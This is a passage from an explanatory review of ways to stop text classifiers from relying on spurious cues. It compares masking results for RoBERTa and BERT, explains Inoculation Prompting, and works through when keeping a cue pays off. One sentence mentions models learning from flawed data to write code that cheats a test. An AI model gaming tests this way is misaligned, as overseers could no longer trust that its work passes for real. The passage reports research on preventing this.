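The rule's weakness is that influential words aren't necessarily spurious. In the first example, "Honestly dull, with one fun scene", the invented weights are −1.6 for "dull", +1.1 for "fun" and +0.7 for "honestly". A linear version of the method would put "dull" and "fun" in the top quarter, so it would penalize the two opinion words but not the filler.

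The researchers trained RoBERTa on three of their four sources and tested it on the fourth, with eight runs for each held-out source. With the penalty on flagged words, the F1 score on tweets, the hardest target, was 0.244 lower than on the training sources. The gap was 0.261 when words were flagged at random and 0.260 without the penalty. Scores varied by 0.015 to 0.028 between runs, so these differences of less than 0.02 are weak evidence that the choice of words mattered. On film, product and hotel reviews, flagging words at random worked about as well as the researchers' selection.

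A more basic comparison is missing, namely plain RoBERTa trained on the same three sources. The appendix does give results for plain RoBERTa trained on one source at a time. The table compares the best of these with the full method, as F1 scores times 100:

| Tested on | Attribution-guided masking, three sources | Plain RoBERTa, best single source |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.3 | 90.9 (Amazon) |
| Amazon | 93.5 | 93.8 (IMDb) |
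| Hotel reviews | 88.1 | 90.5 (Amazon) |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 71.0 (Amazon) |

Choosing the best training source after seeing the results favours plain RoBERTa, but Amazon was the best source for all three other targets, and training on it used a third of the data. There is therefore little sign that masking made the classifier more accurate on new sources, and masking made training two to three times slower.

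The debiasing methods in *UNMASK* and the robust methods that Zhou and colleagues tested on the word "honestly" were similarly disappointing. Training on edited reviews has worked better on data from other sources.

### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Large language models allow a different approach because they can follow instructions during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe a technique meant mainly to stop models from learning bad behaviour, such as writing code that cheats a test, from flawed training data. They also tried it on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews.

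They filtered the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the cue easy to learn. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with an extra sentence in every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They tested the model without that sentence, on reviews where the correlation was reversed.

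The idea is that the instruction already makes the model follow the cue, so training has little reason to build the cue into the model itself. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as an equation:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose ambiance reviews score 2.5 points higher than others in the training data, and the instruction alone makes the untrained model rate them 2.0 points higher. With k at 1, training with the instruction adds only 0.5 points of bias. If the untrained model has no such bias without the instruction, ordinary training adds the full 2.5 points.

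In the experiment, the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted cue. Instructions about another topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so an unusual training prompt was not enough. Instructions that made the untrained model follow the cue more strongly also protected it better, with a correlation of 0.90. A second experiment used food as the cue and didn't list the topics, and the technique again worked better than the alternatives.

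This method requires more knowledge of the cue than the others, because someone has to describe the cue in words. That is possible for a topic like ambiance but difficult for a hundred function words that each correlate weakly with one label. The researchers tested the method only on correlations they had planted and then reversed, so its effect under a natural shift is unknown. It also had a side effect when the test prompt mentioned the link with ambiance, as the model trained with the instruction then followed that link more than a model trained without the instruction.

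### When a cue is worth keeping

One objection is that if the only goal is accurate labels, a cue that works in deployment is worth keeping even if it is spurious. Wang and colleagues cite Khani and Liang (2021), who found that removing spurious features can reduce accuracy. Overall accuracy fell in this way in Wang and Culotta's results.

Whether removing the cue improves accuracy depends on how often the cue agrees with the label. Suppose the earlier classifier, which is 95% accurate where the cue agrees and 70% accurate where it conflicts, becomes 86% accurate in both groups when the cue is removed. The two versions are equally accurate when the cue agrees in 64% of reviews, since 0.64 × 95 + 0.36 × 70 = 86. Above that share, keeping the cue gives more correct labels. If the share falls to 20% on another website, the original's accuracy drops to 75%, while the version without the cue stays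 at 86%.

Someone who cares about worst-group accuracy has more reason to remove the cue, but improving the balance between groups doesn't always help anyone. Wang and colleagues also trained BERT to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender predicted the occupation. Masking words such as "she" and "his" during training had this effect:

| | Men (%) | Women (%) | Overall (%) |
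|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 94.02 | 99.50 | 97.46 |
| Masked in training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 92.66 |
| Masked in training and testing | 94.46 | 99.06 | 97.34 |

Masking the words only in training shrank the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but almost entirely by lowering accuracy for women. Masking them in testing as well restored that accuracy and brought back most of the difference.

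The case for keeping a cue is strongest when someone can check that it still works. A shop that predicts star ratings from its own customers' reviews could regularly sample 200 new reviews containing the cue and count how often the cue agrees with the rating. If it agrees in 64% of them, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the shop could detect a drop to 20% but not a small change around the break-even point.
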